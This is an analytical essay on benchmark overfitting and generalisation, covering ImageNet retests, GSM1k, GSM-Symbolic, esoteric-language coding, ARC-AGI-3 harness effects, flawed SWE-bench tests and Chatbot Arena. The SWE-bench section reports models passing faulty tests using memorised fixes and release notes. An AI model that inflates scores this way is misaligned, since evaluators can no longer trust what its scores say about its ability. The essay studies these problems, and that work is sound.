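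Researchers had been testing models on ImageNet for most of a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set for it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They also built one for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. Neither benchmark had unused test images held in reserve, so they repeated the procedures that had produced the originals. For ImageNet, they took images uploaded to the photo site Flickr in a similar period and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. The new ImageNet set contained 10,000 images, and the new CIFAR-10 set contained 2,000.

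Every model scored lower on the new images. These are four of the results, in percent:

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked CIFAR-10 model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| Random features, an older method, on CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| Top-ranked ImageNet model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| AlexNet, on ImageNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

On ImageNet, the loss amounted to about five years of progress. Recht and colleagues divide such a change into three parts:

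L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L is the error rate, S and S′ are the original and new test sets, and D and D′ are the populations of images from which they were drawn. The first bracket represents adaptive overfitting, the second distribution shift, and the third chance variation in the new sample. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one percentage point at most, so the rest of the drop must come from overfitting and distribution shift.

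For a single model, nobody can separate adaptive overfitting from distribution shift. Across many models, they predict different patterns. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old images, later models should have lost more than earlier ones. They lost less. Accuracy on the new ImageNet set followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so each point gained on the old test went with slightly more than a point on the new one. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and they could restore the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images they had collected.

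The smaller losses of later models are weaker evidence against adaptive overfitting than they appear, because the comparison depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a relative change in error rate. The top CIFAR-10 model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, nearly threefold, while the rate for random features rose from 14.4% to 26.9%, less than double. These figures are compatible with a little adaptive overfitting, but probably not with a large amount, which would have moved the most heavily tuned models down the ranking.

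*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) kept the original photographs but corrected their labels. This matters because many photographs show more than one thing, and Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have several plausible labels. Scores on the old and new labels were closely correlated among the less accurate half of the models. The correlation was weaker among the more accurate half, and several models matched the corrected labels better than the original labels did. For high-scoring models, a higher ImageNet score had begun to depend partly on matching the original labellers' quirks, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

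New images of the same objects can also pose a different kind of problem if they are chosen differently. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt describe a version of ImageNet made by searching the captions in LAION, a huge collection of images from the web. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on this version. ImageNet's makers had selected pictures by looking at them, and Shirali and Hardt argue that this favoured stereotypical and overly simple views of each object.

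### New arithmetic problems for language models

The image models in these experiments had a known training set. Contamination is a greater risk with language models, so researchers have a stronger reason to write new problems for them. GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, has 1,319 public test problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 similar problems that people wrote without using language models.

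"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" tested models on new problems written to resemble those in GSM8K. It also checked that the new problems were no harder than the old ones, which had been a difficulty in the ImageNet experiment. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two models from before the release of GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

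The models with the largest drops scored about eight points lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or none. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. For a model that solves 70% of such problems, the difference between its scores on two tests of this length has a standard error of about 1.8 points. An eight-point drop is therefore good evidence of overfitting, but a drop of one or two points could be chance.

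Memorisation seems to explain part of the overfitting. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. But even the overfitted models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy dropped by six points, yet it still solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models' scores dropped so little. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may be able to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. One model is weak evidence, but arithmetic supports the same conclusion.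 Memorising an answer raises a model's score only if it would otherwise get that problem wrong, so a model that can solve 95% of the problems can gain at most five percentage points from memorising the whole test. The small drops therefore support claim 2 for the leading models, but they do not show that the training data was clean.

The models in this experiment date from mid-2024 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so anyone repeating the experiment with today's models should write a new set of problems.

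### Changed names, numbers and clauses

Altering old problems takes less work than writing new ones and gives the experimenter more control. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. They gave the resulting 50 versions of the 100-problem test to 25 language models.

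Gemma2-9B's best score across versions was more than 12 points above its worst, and for Phi-3.5-mini the gap was about 15 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this variation as a sign that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. However, chance would produce a similar spread. Suppose a model always solves half of the templates and solves the others 60% of the time, whatever names and numbers they contain. Its average is 80%, and its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The highest of 50 such scores should exceed the lowest by about 16 points. A pupil who made careless mistakes at the same rate would vary just as much, so the spread shows that the models are unreliable but not why.

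For 21 of the 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the scores on the altered ones. When they changed only the names, the centre stayed close to the original score, but when they changed the numbers, it fell. Memorisation would have this effect, because a memorised answer stays correct when the names change but not when the numbers do. The 21 results are not independent, because all the models took the same 100 original problems, and if those happened to have easy numbers, every model's original score would have been higher. Mirzadeh and colleagues reduced that risk by drawing the new numbers from similar ranges. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8b, so these results, like those from GSM1k, show that overfitting varied greatly between models.

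The researchers then made the problems longer by adding clauses. In one example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. One added clause cuts the per-minute price to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which lowers the total to $24. A second takes 25% off any bill above $10, which lowers the total further to $18. Accuracy fell at an increasing rate as the researchers added clauses.

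Mirzadeh and colleagues see this acceleration as evidence against formal reasoning. If a model had the same 5% chance of error at every step, its accuracy would fall from 81% at four steps to 77% at five and 74% at six, so the losses would shrink slightly. The later steps must therefore be harder, perhaps because models struggle with long problems, or perhaps because the steps themselves are more difficult, since the discount requires a comparison and a percentage. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that an added clause does not always mean exactly one more step of reasoning. Giving the same problems to people would help separate these explanations.

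GSM-Symbolic's last alteration added a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. All the models did much worse on these problems, and Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 65%.

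A pupil who has learned that every number in a school problem matters might make the same mistake. Mirzadeh and colleagues give a similar explanation for the models, whose training problems probably contained only the necessary information. They also showed the models eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem that lacked the distracting clause. Most of the stronger models they examined still failed to recover, even though the examples showed the correct method. This is evidence against claim 3 for those models, because a useful ability to do arithmetic includes knowing which numbers to use. The newest models in the experiment date from 2024, and later ones may handle such clauses better.

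### Known tasks in unfamiliar programming languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) moved much further from the familiar problems. They wrote 80 programming tasks, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and asked five language models to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages. Programmers invent esoteric languages as puzzles or jokes and almost never use them for practical work. The models received the documentation for each language, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all six of its tests. The table gives the best score any model achieved in each language and the number of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub tagged with that language.

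| Language | How a program works | Projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | ordinary commands | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | eight commands that act on a tape of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | commands on a two-dimensional grid | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | combinations of a few basic functions | 25 | 1.2% |
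| Shakespeare | dialogue in a play | 11 | 2.5% |

The 11.2% came from GPT-5.4, which solved nine of the 80 Befunge-98 tasks after seeing the errors from its earlier attempts. All nine were in the easiest quarter of the test, and no model solved a harder task in any esoteric language. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 points.

Sharma and Chopra present the gap as a failure to transfer problem-solving to unfamiliar languages. The models clearly knew the algorithms, since the best ones solved every task in Python. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's programs failed before they could run, which suggests that the model had not learned the grammar. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it usually wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing. Unfamiliarity with the languages explains the programs that could not run well, although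 a system that learned quickly might have picked up the grammar from the documentation.

The languages are also hard to use. To print a capital A in Brainfuck, a program has to raise a memory cell to 65, either one unit at a time or with a loop. Each language can express any algorithm, but the same task can be harder in one than in another. A Python programmer with the same manual might also do badly. The table supports this objection. Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace and far fewer than Brainfuck, yet it produced the best score, so the amount of public code does not predict the results well. Sharma and Chopra themselves say that the exotic syntax matters more than the shortage of training data.

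Models seem to do better in an esoteric programming language when it resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that models given documentation and a few examples could write some correct code in four other esoteric languages, though far less than in common languages. In Pyth, one of the four, examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Sharma and Chopra attribute the gain to Pyth's similarity to Python.

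In a follow-up experiment, described in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra changed the harness. They gave six models a workspace for editing files and running programs, and set them tasks from the same benchmark in every language except Unlambda. Vaughan (2026) reports in a blog post about the experiment, *The Metaprogramming Reflex*, that GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. In the earlier experiment, GPT-5.4 had averaged about 5% across the same four languages with its best prompting method.

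GPT-5.4 and Opus often wrote Python programs to generate code in the esoteric languages instead of writing it directly, and then tested and corrected those programs. In a later post, Vaughan (2026) reports that forbidding this strategy lowered scores by up to 63 points. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but the change in scores is large enough to rule out the simplest reading of the original result, that GPT-5.4 lacked the general ability to solve these tasks. With a workspace, it could solve nearly all of them. It used its existing programming skills rather than becoming fluent in Brainfuck, and many engineers would consider that approach a good solution.

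The weaker agents had the same tools and gained much less. Vaughan (2026), in another post, reports a gap of 88.4 points between the best and worst of the six agents, compared with 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. Agents with similar scores on familiar work therefore differed widely on unfamiliar work. Part of that difference came from helper code that Opus had written for building generators. When the researchers gave the other models this code, which contained no solved tasks, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved sharply, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still performed poorly. Written advice about the strategy made little difference.

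### Giving every model the same preparation

One way to test whether preparation explains a gap between models is to give them all the same preparation and test them again. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 base models, which are language models not yet adapted for conversation. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as practising on multiple-choice questions. Unlike contamination, this does not require the test's own problems, and they regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

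They used GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and compared models from before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report training practices of this kind. Newer models often use more computation, which raises scores on its own, so the researchers fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is a model's accuracy, C the amount of computation in its training, c the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and r the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ measures the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

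The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models, giving them a short period of extra training. For MMLU, this training used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. Afterwards, the difference between the generations was small and no longer statistically significant on either test.

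The researchers also deliberately recreated the gap between newer and older models. They fine-tuned only some of the older models, which gained an advantage about as large as the newer generation's. The advantage disappeared when they further fine-tuned all the older models.

To find out what the newer models had learned, the researchers changed the format of the questions. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the ARC Challenge, a set of school questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, evaluators normally check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the text. Older and newer models scored about the same in that format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, the newer models scored much higher than the older ones. When they removed the listed options from MMLU, the newer models lost their advantage on that test. Leaked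 test questions would not explain this pattern, because the questions stayed the same. The newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions, and had little or no advantage in knowledge at equal computation. The order of the options can also affect scores. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which changing the order lowered accuracy on MMLU by up to 13%.

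The GSM8K result needs a different interpretation. Practice on 600,000 mathematics examples may well teach a model mathematics, which is what the test is supposed to measure, and extra practice is no reason to dismiss the resulting skill. Someone choosing a model to use tomorrow needs the ordinary score, which shows how well the model performs as it is. A comparison after equal preparation shows how well each model performs once trained for the task, and is more useful for judging whether a developer has found a better way to build models.

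The adjustment also moved models in the rankings by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one model moved by 21 places. Shuffling the 56 models at random would move each by about 19 places on average, so the rankings kept much of their original order. Still, these shifts are much larger than those among the ImageNet models, which had all been trained on essentially the same images. Language models differ greatly in what they were trained on, and their rankings partly reflect that.

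### Retraining image models on a different dataset

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked whether researchers would have made the same progress if they had spent the 2010s competing on a very different benchmark. Their benchmark has 1,000 categories with about 1,000 pictures in each, like ImageNet, but is otherwise as different as they could make it. They chose categories that are not in ImageNet, selected pictures from the web by their captions, and did not have people check the labels.

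They then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch on the new pictures, from AlexNet to the more recent vision transformers, and gave each design the same budget for tuning. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, much lower than the 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and the best scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on each. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the experiment as part of the broader puzzle of why heavily reused benchmarks give reliable rankings at all.

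This is good evidence that developers did not merely find designs suited to ImageNet's own pictures. However, nine landmark designs can keep their ranking more easily than fifty designs with similar accuracy. Salaudeen and Hardt note that rankings did not replicate cleanly in earlier work on smaller and older datasets, although accuracy on those datasets still correlated strongly with accuracy on ImageNet.

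ImageNot also tests network designs rather than trained networks. A network trained on ImageNet could not name any ImageNot category without further training. When other researchers tested ImageNet models on photographs of objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points. A design can therefore work well on many kinds of picture even though each network trained from it performs poorly on pictures unlike its own training data.

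### What would count against these findings

Rankings of similarly trained systems have replicated much better than their scores. This conclusion would be doubtful if the most heavily tuned systems fell below their older rivals, by more than sampling error, on a rebuilt version of a popular benchmark. It is already weaker for language models, whose rankings changed a lot when the models were given equal preparation. It would be weaker still if a new test changed the order of equally prepared models.

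Most of the evidence for claim 2 among leading language models comes from school arithmetic tests run in 2024. A drop in scores on an unpublished set of new problems would count against the claim if people and uncontaminated models found the new problems no harder than the old ones. For a model that solves about 95% of the problems on tests as long as GSM8K and GSM1k, the drop would have to exceed about 1.7 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Developers might also take steps that keep claim 2 true for arithmetic but not for other subjects, so similar sets in law or medicine would be more informative than another one in arithmetic.

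For claim 3, results have depended on how different the new task is from the old one and on what resources the model has. GPT-5.4's nearly perfect score in programming languages where it had previously failed favours the view that strong models have transferable skills. If leading models could not use a language that Python programmers could learn in an afternoon, even with the same manual and tools, that would be strong evidence against this view. The strongest evidence against the opposite view, that models succeed only at what they have practised, would be models keeping their scores on newly invented kinds of task without examples or special tools.

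## The record of public benchmarks when developers aim at them

Outside controlled experiments, a public benchmark's problems usually stay fixed while developers watch the scores, train new models and choose which results to publish. The models also become more capable during this time. The record shows how scores change under these conditions, but the changes often have several possible explanations.

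### How soon benchmarks stop separating the leading models

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks to find out which could still tell the best models apart. They drew mainly on tests that large developers had used in their own reports between January 2022 and November 2025. For each benchmark, they took the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, and compared the gap between them with a measure of uncertainty, σ:

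σ = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

saturation index = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / σ)²)

Here *n* is the number of test problems. The index is 1 if the five leading models score the same, and it approaches 0 as the gap between the first and fifth grows. On a test of 1,000 problems with a top score of 90%, the index is 0.94 if the fifth model scores 88% and 0.28 if it scores 80%. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

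That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n*, because a few enormous benchmarks would otherwise have almost no uncertainty and seem unsaturated whatever their scores. This makes σ much larger than the usual standard error. On the 1,000-problem test, a gap of almost five points between first and fifth place would still count as high saturation, although it is more than three times the usual standard error. With the usual formula, the index for the two-point gap drops from 0.94 to 0.13. When Akhtar and colleagues applied the usual formula to all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five bands. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

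Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that also included features such as answer format, language and citation count. The effect of age is modest. About 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant on its own. Developers have had more time both to tune their models to an old test and to build better models, and either would bring the top scores closer together. The effect of test size is partly built into the index, since the formula includes the number of problems, *n*. If the 1,000-problem test had 10,000 problems and the scores stayed at 90% and 88%, its index would fall from 0.94 to 0.82.

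Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test problems, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If about half of all private benchmarks were saturated, the share in a sample of four would have a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the study could miss even a large benefit from secrecy. Secrecy prevents a model from scoring well by memorising answers, but a model that has learned the skill will saturate a private test too. The finding therefore does not settle whether private problems help support claim 2, that a model would do equally well on new problems of the same kind.

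Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a test is valid and the leading models all approach full marks, saturation may mean that the models have mastered the task. The index cannot distinguish this from five models all stuck at 20%, which they call stagnation, because it measures how well a benchmark separates models. Someone who wants to know whether the models can do the task has to look at the scores and the problems themselves.

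Benchmarks written by experts tended to be less saturated than others of similar age. The study's examples include ARC-AGI, the puzzle series that Chollet began in 2019.

### ARC-AGI, a series designed to resist preparation

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. A simple rule might be that every blue shape slides down until it hits a grey line. The rules rely on basic ideas such as objects and counting rather than school knowledge. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should help little. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the series and runs competitions on it, also keeps some of the puzzles hidden.

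These precautions did not stop the first version from reaching saturation. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had both scored 98.5% on it, according to the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Akhtar and colleagues' example of a durable benchmark could no longer separate two of the leading models.

Developers had an incentive to aim at the puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores alongside new models in 2025. The report identifies the "refinement loop" as the year's main advance. In one form, a system writes a program that might express the puzzle's rule, runs it on the example pairs, uses the errors to improve it, and repeats until the program fits the examples.

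A refinement loop can check a guess against a puzzle's example pairs before submitting it. This isn't cheating, because every puzzle includes the pairs, but many practical tasks offer no such check. A lawyer drafting a contract, for example, cannot test it against three solved examples to see whether it is right. A system that depends on this feedback could therefore do well on new puzzles but fail at tasks that don't provide it.

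*ARC Prize 2025* also describes networks with as few as seven million parameters that achieved competitive results without pretraining. Such a network is far smaller than a language model and has no general knowledge of the world. Like Sanghi and Dowe's IQ-test program, it is a narrow system that does well on a test of general reasoning. For such a system, a high ARC-AGI score supports claim 2 but gives little evidence about claim 3, success on other kinds of task.

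### Version 3 and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small two-dimensional games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying actions and watching what happens, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize has published 25 games but ranks models on a separate, "semi-private" set. Those games are not fully secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to computers that its developer controls.

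The score depends on both success and efficiency, which is measured by comparing the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48%. Both can be true, because an average player may fail some levels and need more actions than the human baseline on others.

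Scores on the hidden games rose quickly. ARC Prize's paper on version 3 gave the best score at release as 0.5%. In July 2026, ARC Prize reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The harnesses differ mainly in what they let the model remember. Current models write out private reasoning before they act. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published five weeks earlier, the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, keeping the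 reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested Astra under both conditions. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. ARC Prize ran each harness with six settings for how much the model reasons before acting:

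| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% is the best of six results, but the lowest is 96.7%, so choosing the best inflated the score very little. Memory mattered far more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

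Astra's 62.7% is the right figure for comparing it with earlier models under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, but TNW's headline understates it. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which a change of harness cannot explain.

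The 99.9% is more informative about whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. People remember their own reasoning when they play, and OpenAI's products let its models do the same. The adapter did not supply the rules of any game. With the adapter and the maximum setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had recruited its roughly 500 players from the general public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. However, ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should also be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down.

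Because the games were hidden and each had its own mechanics, the 99.9% score is strong evidence for claim 2 and some evidence for claim 3. The main doubt is how much practice the system had on similar games during training, which the efficiency score leaves out because it counts actions only from the start of each game. A developer could build thousands of games in the style of the 25 public ones and train a model on them. The same score would then be less impressive by Chollet's definition of intelligence, which accounts for a system's earlier training.

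Some evidence suggests that this kind of skill extends beyond ARC-AGI. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the end of the model's training data. Sol used a different harness for this, and in the same period it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. If OpenAI's account is right, that score seriously understated the model's ability to learn new games.

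ARC Prize does not treat the result as support for claim 4, success on tasks in general. It calls Astra a step-function change in capability but says it is not claiming general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, always respond to an action in the same way, and end when the player wins. Running a small business for a year would differ in all these respects.

### Faulty and familiar problems in SWE-bench

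ARC-AGI answers are easy to mark because each puzzle has one correct grid. Marking a computer program is harder, and the history of SWE-bench shows how much this can affect scores. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a user's description of a fault and the code from before the fix. It must change the code to pass tests it cannot see.

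Some of the original SWE-bench problems were impossible to solve as written. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original problems in 2024 to remove those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI kept 500 problems, and its GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of them. The leading models had reached 80.9% by early 2026, but had gained only six points in the previous six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

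For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, of two main kinds:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the solution that a correct repair didn't need. In one case, the tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used any other name would fail.
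- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description had left out. One problem came from a repair that had fixed three separate faults. The description covered one of them, but the tests covered all three.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model often failed, which are more likely to be faulty than the rest. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full test, and the true error rate could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score about 84%, so 81% was already close to the limit for a model with no inside knowledge. The research institute Epoch AI had earlier described the test's error rate as relatively low and put it at 5–10%. Its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, still gives that estimate but now labels the test "Flawed".

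On their own, these faults would lower scores and make models look less capable than they are. But SWE-bench takes its problems from public code that developers also use for training, and a model that has seen the original fix can pass an unfair test. In one problem, the tests required an "edit_only" setting that the description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from the software's published release notes. In total, the model solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added about six points to its score.

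OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about the test, for up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions, in places word for word. This is good evidence of contamination in all three, though it does not show how much contamination raised each model's score. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, and concludes that higher scores on the test no longer mean that models are meaningfully better at developing software.

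That conclusion is well supported for differences of a few points near the top of the scale, where a model can gain by remembering what the faulty tests require. It applies less clearly to the earlier rise from 33% to about 75%. OpenAI itself says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release.

In the same article, OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best score on the test's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of these problems, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, software agents examined the problems and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In the other, five experienced engineers examined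 each problem, and 249 were judged broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test is broken.

Some of these faults raise scores instead of lowering them. For 9.4% of all the problems, the engineers judged that the most common fault was tests that checked too little, so a model could pass with an incomplete repair. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that solved all the sound ones would score 70% from those alone, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done this with incomplete repairs, by guessing what strict tests required, or by knowing the answers. Errors that raise scores and errors that lower them do not reliably cancel out, because they affect different problems and may favour different models.

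Passing the tests is also not enough to make a repair acceptable to a software project. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review changes that had passed the automatic tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected many of them. The review covered only three of the 12 projects, with 95 of the 500 problems, but the models' pass rates there were similar to those on the full test. A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't follow the project's conventions, which the automatic tests do not check. The score therefore measures something narrower than the ability to do a programmer's job, even for problems with no faults.

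### Chatbot Arena and the choice of what to submit

Chatbot Arena has no answer key that could contain errors and no fixed set of problems that could leak. Visitors to the website type any request they like, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a rating for each model, much like a chess rating. A developer cannot memorise requests that nobody has written yet, but it can still choose which models to enter and which results to publish.

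*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined two million contests on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers. The contests took place between January 2024 and April 2025 and involved 243 models from 42 providers. The paper concluded that a small group of companies could privately test many versions of a model and release only the best. It found that one provider had tested 27 private versions. It also argued that these companies received a disproportionate share of the votes and data, which they could use to tune their models to the preferences of Arena visitors.

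The researchers had a stake in the question. Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, published a summary of the findings as its own work. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the researchers say they first contacted the organisers in November 2024 because one of their own models seemed to be appearing in too few contests.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. According to LMArena, any provider may test as many versions as the system has capacity for, and it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. LMArena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it tested for OpenAI or xAI. It also objects to an experiment in which training on Arena data improved a model's results by 112%, because the results came from a fixed set of 500 requests judged by a language model, not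 from the Arena itself.

The two sides disagree most about how much a company gains by testing many versions. LMArena says the paper's figure of more than 100 rating points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. It estimates the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. On a chess-style rating scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of votes against the other model, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

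A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for luck. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 equally good versions should score about 14 points too high. This advantage fades as new votes come in. To gain 100 points by picking the best of 27 versions, a company would need versions whose true ratings had a standard deviation of about 50 points. That is possible, but visitors would then really prefer the winning version, and it would keep its lead as new votes came in. LMArena regards this as the leaderboard working as intended, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model.

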